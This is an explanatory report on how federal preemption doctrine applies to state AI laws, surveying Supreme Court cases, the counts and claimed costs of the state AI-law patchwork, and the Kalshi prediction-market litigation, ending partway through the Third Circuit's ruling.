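# Federal preemption of state AI laws and the regulatory patchwork

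## How federal law overrides state law

Federal preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. Congress and the state legislatures can regulate the same company, product or activity, and courts decide which rule governs when the two conflict. States have written most of the country's AI-specific law, and since 2025 the White House, federal agencies and members of Congress have tried to displace it. Whether they succeed depends mostly on doctrine the Supreme Court developed in cases about grain warehouses, airbags, generic drugs and immigrants' identity papers.

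Federal preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when their own state's laws conflict. The federal law must itself be valid, and under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order states to make or refrain from making laws. Even where no federal statute exists, courts can use the dormant Commerce Clause to strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce.

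Congress can preempt state law by statute. A federal agency can also preempt state law if Congress has given it the power to make binding rules and it stays within that power. This limit matters for the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement on AI accuracy. In a 2026 concurrence that no other justice joined, Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether agencies can preempt state law even then. He argued that agency action does not fit easily under the Supremacy Clause, which covers only the Constitution, treaties and "Laws" made by Congress and the president together. The majority opinion in the same case, which Thomas also joined, let an agency's decision displace state law.

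### Express preemption

That case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. He sued the manufacturer, Monsanto, under Missouri law for failing to warn him, and a jury awarded him more than $1 million. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and federal regulations required Monsanto to use the approved label. The federal pesticide statute also bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

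A clause like that is express preemption, in which Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law and a court decides whether the wording covers a particular state rule. The Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, noted that the split did not follow the usual ideological lines. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a duty to warn that juries enforce through damages is a state "requirement", just as a statute would be, and that Missouri's duty went beyond the federal one.

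Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a dissent that Justice Neil Gorsuch joined, accepted the test but disputed how the majority applied it. Preemption clauses with this wording allow state duties that merely duplicate federal ones. The pesticide statute itself forbids labels that omit a necessary warning, so in her view Missouri was enforcing the same duty. Kavanaugh replied that her comparison was far too general, because EPA had made a specific decision about this label. Many such cases depend on how broadly the court describes the two rules, since almost any state safety rule matches a federal one if both are described broadly enough.

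Kavanaugh noted, however, that states remain free to regulate the sale and use of pesticides, and could ban one outright, because the statute reserves that power to them. Where a preemption clause does apply, a company does not have to show any hardship. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer that the Congressional Research Service prepared for Congress, describes a 2012 case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the federal rules and California's stricter ones. The California rules were still preempted because the clause in that case barred states from adding to the federal rules.

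### Field preemption

Often Congress writes no preemption clause, or writes one that does not cover the state law in dispute. Courts may then infer preemption from the rest of the federal law. The broadest form is field preemption, where federal law leaves states no room to regulate in a whole area. A court may infer it from federal regulation so pervasive that Congress must have meant to leave nothing for the states to add, or from a federal interest so dominant that it is presumed to rule out state enforcement on the same subject.

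The leading modern example of field preemption is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona et al. v. United States* (2012). Arizona had made it a state crime for immigrants to fail to complete or carry the registration papers that federal law already required. The state correctly argued that its law had the same aim as the federal one and adopted the same standards, but the Court still held it preempted. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that Congress had built a full registration scheme with its own penalties, and that when Congress occupies a field, "even complementary state regulation is impermissible." Arizona's law would have let the state prosecute people whom federal officials had decided not to prosecute.

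Field preemption displaces even state laws that support the federal scheme, so the Court is reluctant to find it. Adkins and colleagues explain that a detailed federal statute is not enough by itself, since Congress often legislates in detail without intending to occupy a field. The Court also tends to define fields narrowly. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, yet in 1983 the Court upheld a California statute that blocked new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because the state's concern was the economics of the plants. Laws that apply to everyone are also more likely to survive than laws aimed at the regulated industry. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015), state antitrust claims against natural gas pipelines survived on that ground.

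### Conflict preemption

Conflict preemption applies when a state rule clashes with a federal rule, even if federal law does not occupy the field. The clearest case is impossibility, where nobody can obey both rules. In the Supreme Court's example, if federal law banned the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, no avocado could be legally sold in that state, so federal law would override the state rule.

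In real disputes, it can be less clear whether a company can obey both laws. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients harmed by generic drugs sued the manufacturers under state law for inadequate warnings. Federal law required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label, so the manufacturers could not change it alone. The patients argued that the manufacturers could have asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change the brand-name label, which would have changed theirs. The Court held that compliance is impossible, and federal law wins, when a company cannot satisfy both laws without federal permission or help. Two years later, in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett*, the Court rejected the argument that a company can always obey both laws by withdrawing its product, an argument that would have left almost no cases where compliance was impossible.

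Preemption protects manufacturers of brand-name drugs less than it protects generic manufacturers. Brand-name manufacturers may strengthen their warnings without waiting for FDA approval, so in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court held that federal law did not preempt a patient's suit. A patient's claim can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic.

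Obstacle preemption covers state laws that a company could obey but that would frustrate the "full purposes and objectives" of Congress. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) is the standard example. The plaintiffs claimed that Honda had negligently designed a car without a driver's airbag. Federal law allowed Honda to install one, but the Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose among several passive restraints to lower costs, encourage new designs and give the public time to accept airbags. A state-law duty to install airbags at once would have defeated that plan, so the claims failed. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal standard let carmakers choose between two kinds of rear seatbelt. The Court let the state claim proceed because the department had offered that choice for minor reasons of design and cost, and preserving it was not an important regulatory goal.

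A second example is Arizona's immigration law, which also made it a crime for unauthorized immigrants to seek or perform work. Congress had considered criminal penalties for these workers but chose civil ones, so Arizona's harsher penalty upset the balance Congress had struck. The federal statute's express preemption clause covered penalties on employers but not on workers. Arizona's penalty was still preempted, because courts can find implied preemption of state laws that an express clause doesn't cover.

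The obstacle test gives judges the most latitude of any preemption test, since they must decide what Congress was trying to achieve and how much interference is too much. The Court has warned against a "freewheeling judicial inquiry" into tension between state law and federal goals. Justice Thomas would abandon the test because, in his view, it strikes down state laws based on purposes that Congress never enacted. Justice Gorsuch joined that call in 2020. Adkins and colleagues still counted it a minority view in 2023, but a litigant who relies on purpose alone risks losing at least two votes.

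### The presumption against preemption

Courts start with a presumption against preemption. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court held that judges should assume Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic police powers, their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". A state can still lose despite this presumption. In *Rice* itself, a dispute about a grain warehouse, most of the state-law claims failed because Congress had amended the federal warehouse statute to make the Secretary of Agriculture's authority over federally licensed warehouses exclusive.

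The presumption against preemption now matters little where Congress has written an express clause. It helps courts infer an intention that Congress left unstated, but when Congress has stated its intention, they can read the text. The Supreme Court took that view in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), which concerned an express clause in the federal Bankruptcy Code. At least four federal appeals courts have since dropped the presumption in express cases. The Third Circuit, based in Philadelphia, has kept it for subjects that states have historically regulated. The pesticide cases show the shift. In 2005 the Court, interpreting the same clause that later defeated Durnell's claim, described a "duty to accept the reading that disfavors pre-emption". The *Durnell* majority in 2026 did not mention the presumption.

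The presumption against preemption is also unreliable in implied preemption cases. The Court found preemption in *Geier* and several other cases without mentioning it. A state defending its law can count on the presumption to frame the argument when Congress has written nothing about state law, but not for much more.

### Savings clauses, floors and ceilings

Congress can also preserve some state laws by including a savings clause in a federal statute. The effect of a savings clause depends greatly on its specific words (Duke University, 2022). Some clauses preserve any state law that gives consumers more protection than the federal law, which makes the federal rule a floor that displaces only weaker state rules. A ceiling also displaces stricter ones. Congress need not use either word. The pesticide clause makes EPA's label both a floor and a ceiling, and in *Geier* the department's wish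 for a mix of restraints worked as a ceiling although the rule did not forbid airbags.

*Geier* also shows that a savings clause may not preserve state-law claims. The car-safety statute said that complying with federal standards did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the judge-made law that governs most injury suits. Because of that provision, the Court read the express preemption clause narrowly and held that it did not bar the suit against Honda. But the plaintiffs still lost because the Court found that their suit conflicted with federal objectives. Legislators who want to preserve state law therefore have to address implied preemption too.

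### Federal law, not federal preferences

Every test so far begins with a federal statute or a binding rule. *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) addressed whether federal enforcement priorities can also preempt state law. Kansas had convicted three immigrants without work authorization who used other people's Social Security numbers on tax-withholding forms, and they argued that federal immigration law preempted the prosecutions. Five justices rejected the argument, according to Willamette Law Online's *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Justice Samuel Alito wrote for them that federal law outranks state law under the Constitution, but the "priorities or preferences of federal officers" in enforcing criminal law do not.

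The legal force of that sentence is debatable. An analysis on SCOTUSblog treats it as dicta, a remark that the decision did not need, and contrasts it with *Arizona*, where the majority worried about a state upsetting federal enforcement choices. The facts support calling it dicta, because Kansas had not upset federal priorities. According to the opinion, which the Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group, reprints in part, federal authorities played a role in all three cases and the federal government backed Kansas. Still, a majority of the justices endorsed the sentence, and it gives a state whose law displeases the administration in office a strong starting point, because officials who want the law gone have to find a statute or a binding rule that displaces it.

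### One chatbot label under several federal laws

A hypothetical example shows how much preemption depends on the wording of the federal law. Suppose Congress requires every chatbot to display the sentence "You are talking to an AI," and a state requires the same sentence followed by "It can make mistakes, and the company may keep what you type." A chatbot company sues to block the state law.

If the federal statute requires only a one-sentence on-screen label, a state law requiring a longer one probably survives. The federal statute has no express preemption clause, and a one-sentence requirement is hardly a scheme pervasive enough to occupy the field. A company can obey both laws because the longer label includes the shorter one. Congress evidently wanted users to know that they were talking to a machine, and adding two more facts does not interfere with that purpose. The presumption against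 preemption also favors the state, since consumer protection is a traditional area of state law. If the White House then announced that long labels hurt American companies and that it wanted the state law gone, the announcement would not change this result under the reasoning of *Garcia*.

If Congress required that sentence "and no other text", the company could not display both labels, and the state law would be preempted for impossibility. This would be true even if the company could petition a federal agency for an exception or stop offering chatbots in the state. If the federal statute instead let companies add warnings on their own initiative, the state law would again survive, as the patient's claim did in *Wyeth*.

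The case is closer if Congress tells an agency to design the label, and the agency picks the short sentence after finding that users ignore long ones but does not forbid additions. The company can obey both laws, so it must argue obstacle preemption. *Geier* supports that argument if brevity was central to the agency's plan. If the agency chose the short sentence only to save screen space, the case looks more like *Williamson*, which involved seatbelts. Thomas and Gorsuch would ask where in the statute Congress enacted a preference for brevity.

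Field preemption would require a different statute, one that created a federal commission with exclusive authority over chatbot disclosures, licenses and penalties. That statute would preempt the longer label and even a state law that copied the federal sentence word for word. A general state ban on deceptive business practices would be more likely to survive because it isn't aimed at chatbots, just as the state antitrust laws in *Oneok* weren't aimed at natural gas companies.

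Finally, Congress could address state law directly. Adkins and colleagues describe several stock phrases to which the Supreme Court has given distinct meanings, and each would apply to the longer label a little differently.

| Words that Congress adds | What happens to the state's longer label |
|---|---|
| States may not impose chatbot labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal one | It falls, as in *Durnell*. So does a user's lawsuit that would demand an extra warning. A state label identical to the federal one survives. |
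| States may not enforce any law "related to" chatbot labels | It falls. So may state laws that never mention labels but significantly affect them; the Court reads a similar clause on airline prices that way. |
| States may regulate until a federal rule "covers" the same subject | It falls only where the federal rule substantially takes in the subject. The words about keeping what users type might survive as a separate matter. |
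| States may not enforce "a law or regulation" on chatbot labels that differs from the federal one | It falls. A user's lawsuit over a missing warning may still go ahead, as a suit over boat safety did in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). |
| Nothing in the statute preempts state laws that give users greater protection | It stands, provided a court agrees that the extra words protect users. The federal label is a floor. |

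## The patchwork of state AI laws and its costs

The chatbot company in the example above had to satisfy one state, but AI companies complain mostly about having to satisfy many at once. They call this a patchwork, and the White House cites it as a reason to displace state law.

### How many laws there are

The largest figures in this debate are counts of bills, most of which never pass. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke in March 2026 of fifty states going in fifty directions and cited 1,200 bills. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, of which 144 became law. The 2024 totals were 634 bills and 99 laws.

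Even 144 is a generous figure, because MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) defines "AI-related" broadly enough to include study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Only 28 of the 144 laws put specific duties on private companies that build AI systems (developers) or use them in their business (deployers).

Other trackers use different criteria. For 2025, a Stanford report found 150 laws, according to Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America (2025) had counted 219 by September, and noted that 62% of them came from states Donald Trump won in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) looked only at measures that could affect private companies' AI work, and found 210 bills in 42 states, of which 20 had passed.

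The 2026 figures are still incomplete. Scott Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counts 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025 and 159 laws by the end of that year. The number of bills still rose, to over 1,500 according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups. Brennen's count misses several California laws on chatbots and digital replicas because the governor had until September 30 to sign bills.

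The most useful count for judging the patchwork may be in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies. To test Sacks's claim, Jared Hayden sorted 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, excluding those on self-driving cars. He found that only 33 of them, in 12 states, specifically regulate developers or deployers.

### What the laws cover

| Type of law | What it typically does | 2023–25, by Hayden's count | 2026 |
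|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Bans sexual fakes of real people; restricts or labels AI-made campaign ads | 82 laws in 38 states | Further laws on sexual images, from both parties |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Limits the use of AI in decisions about jobs, insurance, housing or court cases | 26 laws in 14 states | Colorado cut back the broadest one |
| Health | Stops insurers from denying care on an algorithm's recommendation alone | 25 laws in 17 states, including other health uses | At least six more laws on health insurers |
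| Chatbots and minors | Requires notice that the chatbot is not human, and a plan for users who mention self-harm | 10 laws in 8 states | 14 more by July 1; California added others later |
| Employment | Bars discriminatory use of AI in hiring | No separate count; Illinois passed one in 2024 | Connecticut added workplace duties |
| Frontier safety | Makes developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans and report incidents | Two states, California and New York | Illinois, with yearly outside audits |
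| Training data | Makes companies disclose information about the data behind their models | No separate count; California and Connecticut have such laws | New York lawmakers proposed a stricter version |

The rows overlap because Hayden listed each law under every subject it touched. Deepfake laws are the largest group, but most of them punish the person who makes or spreads the fake, so they add little to an AI developer's compliance work.

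State legislators have turned away from broad AI frameworks. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination looked like a model for other states, but they considered about a dozen broad bills on deployers in 2025, and all those on discrimination failed. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of that approach in 2026. Narrower laws spread instead. Only California and New York, both run by Democrats, passed companion-chatbot laws in 2025. Six Democratic and eight Republican states followed in the first half of 2026, mostly building on those two laws. In employment law, states that once asked employers only to disclose their use of AI have begun to demand audits and evidence that the tools do not discriminate, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026).

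### Duplicate, differing and incompatible duties

People use "patchwork" to describe situations that burden companies very differently. If two states impose the same duty, the second law adds little cost beyond legal review. A chatbot operator that already tells Californians they are talking to a machine can show New Yorkers the same notice. Some provisions add no duty, such as the one in Utah's AI statute confirming that fraud committed with AI is still fraud.

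More often the duties differ, and a company can either follow the strictest version everywhere or vary its product by state. Illinois requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, while California and New York require safety plans but not outside audits. An audit satisfies Illinois and breaks no rule in the other two states. Discrimination law is similar. Texas prohibits intentional discrimination with AI and does not accept unequal outcomes alone as proof of intent, whereas Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take care to avoid discriminatory results. A company that met Colorado's test would usually have met the Texas one too.

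Following the strictest rule can mean giving up a market. Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the user is not talking to a human and do not sell the user's data. Illinois forbids AI from conducting therapy with clients. A company can obey both laws by keeping its therapy chatbot out of Illinois, where it loses customers, and still offering it in Utah.

Duties are incompatible only if one state requires what another forbids and the company cannot treat the two states' residents differently. Nobody appears to have published a count of such cases among enacted AI laws. MultiState, Brennen and Hayden sort laws by subject, and none lists a contradiction. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warns of contradictory demands but relies on bills that had not passed. National Law Review's *The Fragmentation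 Problem* (2025) challenges readers to explain how a company could comply with five named state laws at once. The difficulty it describes comes from differing frameworks and disclosure rules, which are expensive but possible to manage.

State laws could still contradict each other. Suppose one state required developers to keep every chat log for five years so that investigators could study accidents, and another required them to delete logs within thirty days. A company that knew where its users lived could keep two sets of records. But if the two states gave opposite orders about how to train a model, the company would have to train two models or stop operating in one of the states. A patchwork could therefore do the most damage through rules on training, though few of the enacted laws include them.

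Hayden concludes that the states are approaching a consensus. Their laws do share concerns, but Hayden concedes that the definitions and deadlines companies must comply with vary. In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, described three ways in which state law tends to develop. States may converge on nearly identical laws; settle on a few frameworks, the strictest of which becomes the national standard (as happened with data privacy); or produce a patchwork of laws too different to group. In January 2026 he thought the last was possible and "perhaps even likely". The chatbot laws passed since then look more like a few related frameworks, though the parties still disagree about age verification and parental control.

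### What compliance is supposed to cost

The main estimate comes from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report for the Common Sense Institute. It estimates that Colorado's 2024 AI law would reduce employment in the state by about 40,000 jobs and state GDP by more than $4 billion in 2030. Business and community leaders founded the institute, which calls itself a voice for free enterprise.

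The economists estimated the loss of 40,000 jobs by assuming that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors: finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. They entered that figure into REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. They chose 1% to illustrate the effect that even a minimal burden could have and did not measure any company's compliance costs, so the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption. A separate calculation for personnel decisions, based on what employers spend on human resources, came to 1,480 lost jobs.

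The job-loss figures for AI developers are based on a study of venture capital after the European Union adopted its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Applying the study's smallest effect, a 17% fall in venture deals, to Colorado gave an estimated loss of 328 jobs. Applying its 39.6% fall in the money raised per deal gave a loss of 764. Young and colleagues then applied roughly the same 40% to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, which gave a loss of 30,359 jobs. The venture capital study doesn't support that step, since a drop in startup funding is not an equal drop in the output of every technology company. The report also mostly leaves out consumers, so it doesn't count the benefit of any discrimination the law prevented.

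Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, extended these results to the nation. They estimated that applying Colorado's requirements nationwide would result in 92,000 fewer jobs because it would slow small businesses' investment in AI. Their larger estimate is a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. It depends on a 1% decline in productivity, which they describe as the Common Sense Institute's projection. However, the institute's 1% was a rise in costs that it assumed as an input to its model, which the Chamber's article presents as a finding.

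More fundamentally, neither estimate measures the cost of a patchwork. The Chamber modeled the same strict rule in every state, and the GDPR is a single regulation for the whole European Union. At most, these estimates show that strict rules are costly, and a federal law as strict as Colorado's would cost as much. Measuring the cost of the patchwork itself would require comparing fifty differing laws with one equally strict law, and these studies don't make that comparison. Colorado has meanwhile scaled back the law on which they are all based.

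The Chamber also reported that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, and that a third would scale down their use of AI under rules like those of Colorado and California. These answers are evidence of worry, but many owners have never had to follow such rules, so their predictions are a weak guide to what they would do. The Chamber's figure of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California covers privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as rules on automated decisions, so AI accounts for only part of it. California's privacy statute also applies only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or personal data, which a local coffee shop like the one in the Chamber's example would rarely reach.

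The evidence that compliance is manageable is no more rigorous. In Axios' *Notes from inside the policy patchwork* (2024), Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum said that most companies could build one compliance operation to handle the variations among state privacy laws, which had turned out more alike than many expected. His remark is an informed impression, and it concerns privacy law rather than AI law. Such an operation will also be easier to build for a company with a legal department than for a startup.

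### Fifty laws on data breaches

Data-breach notification laws offer a longer record of state-by-state regulation. Every state requires companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data. California's law took effect in 2003, and Alabama and South Dakota passed the last two in 2018. Congress considered national versions during those years but passed no general statute to replace the state laws, although federal rules cover some sectors, such as health care.

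State data breach laws differ over what counts as personal data, how quickly a company must notify customers, and whether it must notify them at all if harm is unlikely. California requires the notification letter to include a general description of the breach, while Massachusetts forbids letters to residents from describing the nature of the breach, so companies send Massachusetts customers a different letter.

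A California law also changed practice nationally. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold records to criminals, at first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because only California required notice. After officials in other states protested, the company notified more than 100,000 people outside California, and many legislatures soon passed their own notification laws.

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used federal complaint data from 2002 to 2009 and found that adopting a disclosure law reduced identity theft caused by breaches by a modest 6.1% on average. They could detect this effect because states acted at different times, which let them compare states with and without a law. A single national law would not have allowed that comparison.

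Evidence on cost is weaker. The Ponemon Institute's 2018 survey for IBM, which sells security services, found that American companies spent an average of about $740,000 per data breach on notification, out of a total of about $7.9 million. Notification includes postage and building contact lists as well as working out which laws apply, so differences among state laws can account for only part of the $740,000.

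State data breach laws are easier to comply with than some state AI laws would be. After a breach, a company can tailor its notices to each recipient's state. It can similarly vary a chatbot's reminders by location, and it can publish one safety plan everywhere. Rules on how a company trains a model are harder to accommodate state by state, because residents of every state use the same model.

### The case for one national rule

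Small companies have the strongest complaint. Engine argues that a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in such startups, adds that these companies cannot easily keep their products out of individual states or pass compliance costs on to customers.

Defenders of state law reply that the strictest laws mostly spare small companies. Frontier safety laws apply to the largest developers, and Colorado's 2024 law exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments, according to S&P Global. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which opposes commercial surveillance, argued in *Trump's Big Beautiful Handout to the AI Industry* that the broadest enacted laws mostly concern transparency and that many others target the worst actors. But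 a startup still has to pay someone to read the laws and bills to know whether it is exempt, and Ball found that some proposed bills define AI so broadly that they could cover a camera's autofocus.

Advocates of uniformity also object that one state can end up setting national policy. Crenshaw and Richards argue that the most restrictive state laws effectively bind any business that operates nationwide. This argument is in tension with the complaint about a dozen sets of obligations. If companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, they have one rule in practice, and their objection is to its content. The democratic objection is still serious, because people in Texas can't vote for California's legislators. A federal ceiling would raise a similar problem, since it would stop Californians from adopting protections that most of them want.

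Some state officials also want Congress to preempt state AI laws. Adam Thierer, in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, pointed out that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had called on Congress to preempt laws like his own state's. Polis's change of heart shows that state officials can come to regret a law. Colorado's legislature then delayed the law and cut it back without waiting for Congress, which supports the view of preemption's opponents that states can correct their own mistakes.

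### The case for leaving it to the states

Opponents of preemption value state laws as experiments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes individual states moving first on technology while networks of state officials share what they learn. Colorado's law fits this account because other legislatures watched its troubles and rejected similar bills. But Colorado retreated from the 2024 version before enforcing it, so legislators learned about drafting and politics but not whether such a law reduces discrimination. Experiments also burden fewer people when their effects stay inside the state, and Ball points out that many, perhaps nearly all, of the bills he reviewed would affect companies and users elsewhere.

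States are also faster than Congress. Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills between January 2023 and January 2025 and passed none. The number of states with companion-chatbot laws rose from two to more than a dozen in about a year. Critics respond that speed produces bad law. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that legislators have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of regulating such a new technology. Congress can act on narrow questions. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent.

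The hardest problem for advocates of preemption is that Congress has not passed a general AI statute to replace the state laws. If it preempted them without writing one, the specific duties they impose would disappear. Advocates usually reply that ordinary law would remain, and the Chamber itself says that states should keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws. Those laws would still apply to a company that used AI to cheat customers or reject job applicants because of their race. They would do much less for frontier safety, because the state AI laws require plans and incident reports before anyone is seriously injured, while a lawsuit usually has to wait until afterward.

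Congress could preempt state laws without leaving that gap. Ball wants a federal AI law alongside broad preemption, and Hayden would accept a federal standard that let states set stronger protections for children and consumers. They disagree about how much state law to preempt. Ball thinks Congress cannot remove the troublesome laws one at a time and must preempt broadly, while Hayden warns that the broadest proposals so far would probably have preempted state social media rules too.

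## Prediction markets: how three appeals courts read the Commodity Exchange Act

Congress has not passed a general AI statute, so no court has had to decide how much state law one would displace. A similar question has arisen for prediction markets, whose operators argue that the federal Commodity Exchange Act (CEA) shields them from state gambling law. Four federal appeals courts have ruled on that argument since April 2026. The Third Circuit accepted it, while the Ninth, Sixth and Fourth Circuits sided with the states, though not all for the same reasons.

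### What Kalshi sells

The company in all four cases is Kalshi, a New York firm that runs an exchange for event contracts. For example, a customer can buy "yes" or "no" on whether an earthquake will strike a certain city by a certain date, and the contract pays $1 if the customer is right. A "yes" contract might cost 60 cents, and its price moves with traders' opinion of the odds. Customers also trade on elections, box-office takings and the weather, as Judge Porter recounted in *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) licensed the exchange as a designated contract market in 2020, after a nine-month review.

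Kalshi added sports in January 2025, a month after a competitor did. Judge Nelson (2026), in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad*, put sports at over 90% of Kalshi's trades in 2025 and 95% of its revenue. Customers can trade on who wins a game, by how many points, and whether a particular player scores. They can also combine several predictions for a larger payout, which bettors call a parlay. Kalshi has advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states."

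States call this gambling because the customer's position is the same as a bettor's. Nelson compared someone who bets at Caesars Sportsbook that the Las Vegas Raiders will win by more than 7.5 points with someone who buys a Kalshi contract on the same result. Both risk money and collect more than they risked if the Raiders win by that much. But the state regulates the sportsbook. Nearly 40 states have legalized sports betting in some form, most of them after the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had barred states from authorizing it, in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). Many tax it to fund public programs and regulate it to limit addiction. New Jersey's constitution also forbids bets on college games that take place in the state or involve its teams.

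Kalshi answers that it is an exchange where customers trade with one another, and that it sets no odds and does not profit when they lose. Nelson found that none of this bears on the statutory definition and noted that a Kalshi affiliate trades heavily on the exchange. InGame reported that Tennessee's lawyer, Aaron Bernard, argued that the contracts resemble parimutuel betting, which states already regulate and in which bettors also stake money against each other.

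State regulators began writing to Kalshi in early 2025. New Jersey cited a law that carries fines of up to $100,000 and told Kalshi to stop and to void existing wagers. Nevada's Gaming Control Board accused it of running an unlicensed sports pool. Kalshi sued and asked for preliminary injunctions, arguing that the CEA preempts these laws when a state applies them to a licensed exchange.

### The text they are fighting over

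Congress first regulated futures in 1922, when it put trading in grain futures under the Secretary of Agriculture. A futures contract is a standard agreement to buy or sell something later at a price set now, and farmers and millers use them to guard against price changes. Congress renamed the statute the Commodity Exchange Act (CEA) in 1936. In 1974 it extended the CEA well beyond farm products and created the CFTC to run it. According to Porter, these changes were meant to end a patchwork of state rules. In 2000 Congress added certain events to the Act's list of commodities. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, added swaps. In an ordinary swap, two parties exchange streams of payments, such as fixed-rate interest for variable-rate interest.

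Section 2(a)(1)(A) of title 7 of the U.S. Code gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over transactions involving swaps or futures that take place on a designated contract market. The provision does not mention preempting state law, so courts must decide whom that jurisdiction excludes.

Whether sports contracts fall under the grant depends mainly on the definition of "swap" in section 1a(47). Kalshi relies on one of the definition's six parts, which covers contracts whose payment depends on whether, or to what extent, an "event or contingency" occurs. The event or contingency must also be "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." Most of the other parts concern interest rates, currencies, securities and the like, although the definition also names weather and emissions swaps.

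The definition of a swap matters because section 2(e) forbids ordinary people to enter into one anywhere except on a licensed exchange. If a bet on a football game is a swap when made on a prediction market, the same bet at a casino may be one too, and the casino's customer would then be breaking federal law.

Two savings clauses follow the grant of jurisdiction. One preserves the authority of other federal regulators and of state regulators, but it begins with "Except as hereinabove provided." The other, a separate sentence without that phrase, preserves the jurisdiction of federal and state courts.

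Section 16(e) deals with preemption more directly, but it doesn't address how state gaming laws apply to trades on a licensed exchange. It preserves state statutes for transactions conducted off registered exchanges, and it expressly preempts state gaming laws for certain transactions that the CEA exempts or excludes from its own rules. Kalshi infers that Congress displaced state law on licensed exchanges, since it preserved state law only elsewhere. The states infer that Congress left gaming laws in force there, because it expressly preempted them for other transactions.

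The CEA mentions gaming contracts on exchanges only in the special rule that Dodd-Frank added. Under that rule, the CFTC "may determine" that an event contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, conduct that is illegal under federal or state law, or a similar activity. If the CFTC does so, the exchange may not list the contract. Both sides cite the rule because it gives the CFTC a power rather than a duty. Kalshi reads it as proof that Congress gave decisions about gaming contracts to the CFTC. The states read it as a sign that Congress disliked such contracts and expected state law to keep operating, since the CFTC can ban a contract for involving conduct that is illegal under state law.

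The CFTC then used that power to issue 17 C.F.R. § 40.11, under which an exchange "shall not list for trading" a contract based on an "excluded commodity", the CEA's category for such events, if it involves gaming. Exchanges can nonetheless list a new contract without prior approval by certifying to the CFTC that it complies with the law, and may start selling it the next business day. The CFTC can open a 90-day review, but it has not done so for Kalshi's sports contracts. It has since proposed to rewrite the regulation and now supports Kalshi in court.

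### The Third Circuit: trading on a licensed exchange

The Third Circuit ruled 2–1 for Kalshi on April 6, 2026, leaving in place an injunction against New Jersey. Judge Porter, joined by Chief Judge Michael Chagares, read the definition of a swap literally, so that the outcome of a game need only be "associated with" a potential economic consequence. The majority reasoned that sports contracts are swaps because the result of a professional match affects sponsors, advertisers, television networks, franchises and their cities, and that Kalshi sells these contracts on a licensed exchange.

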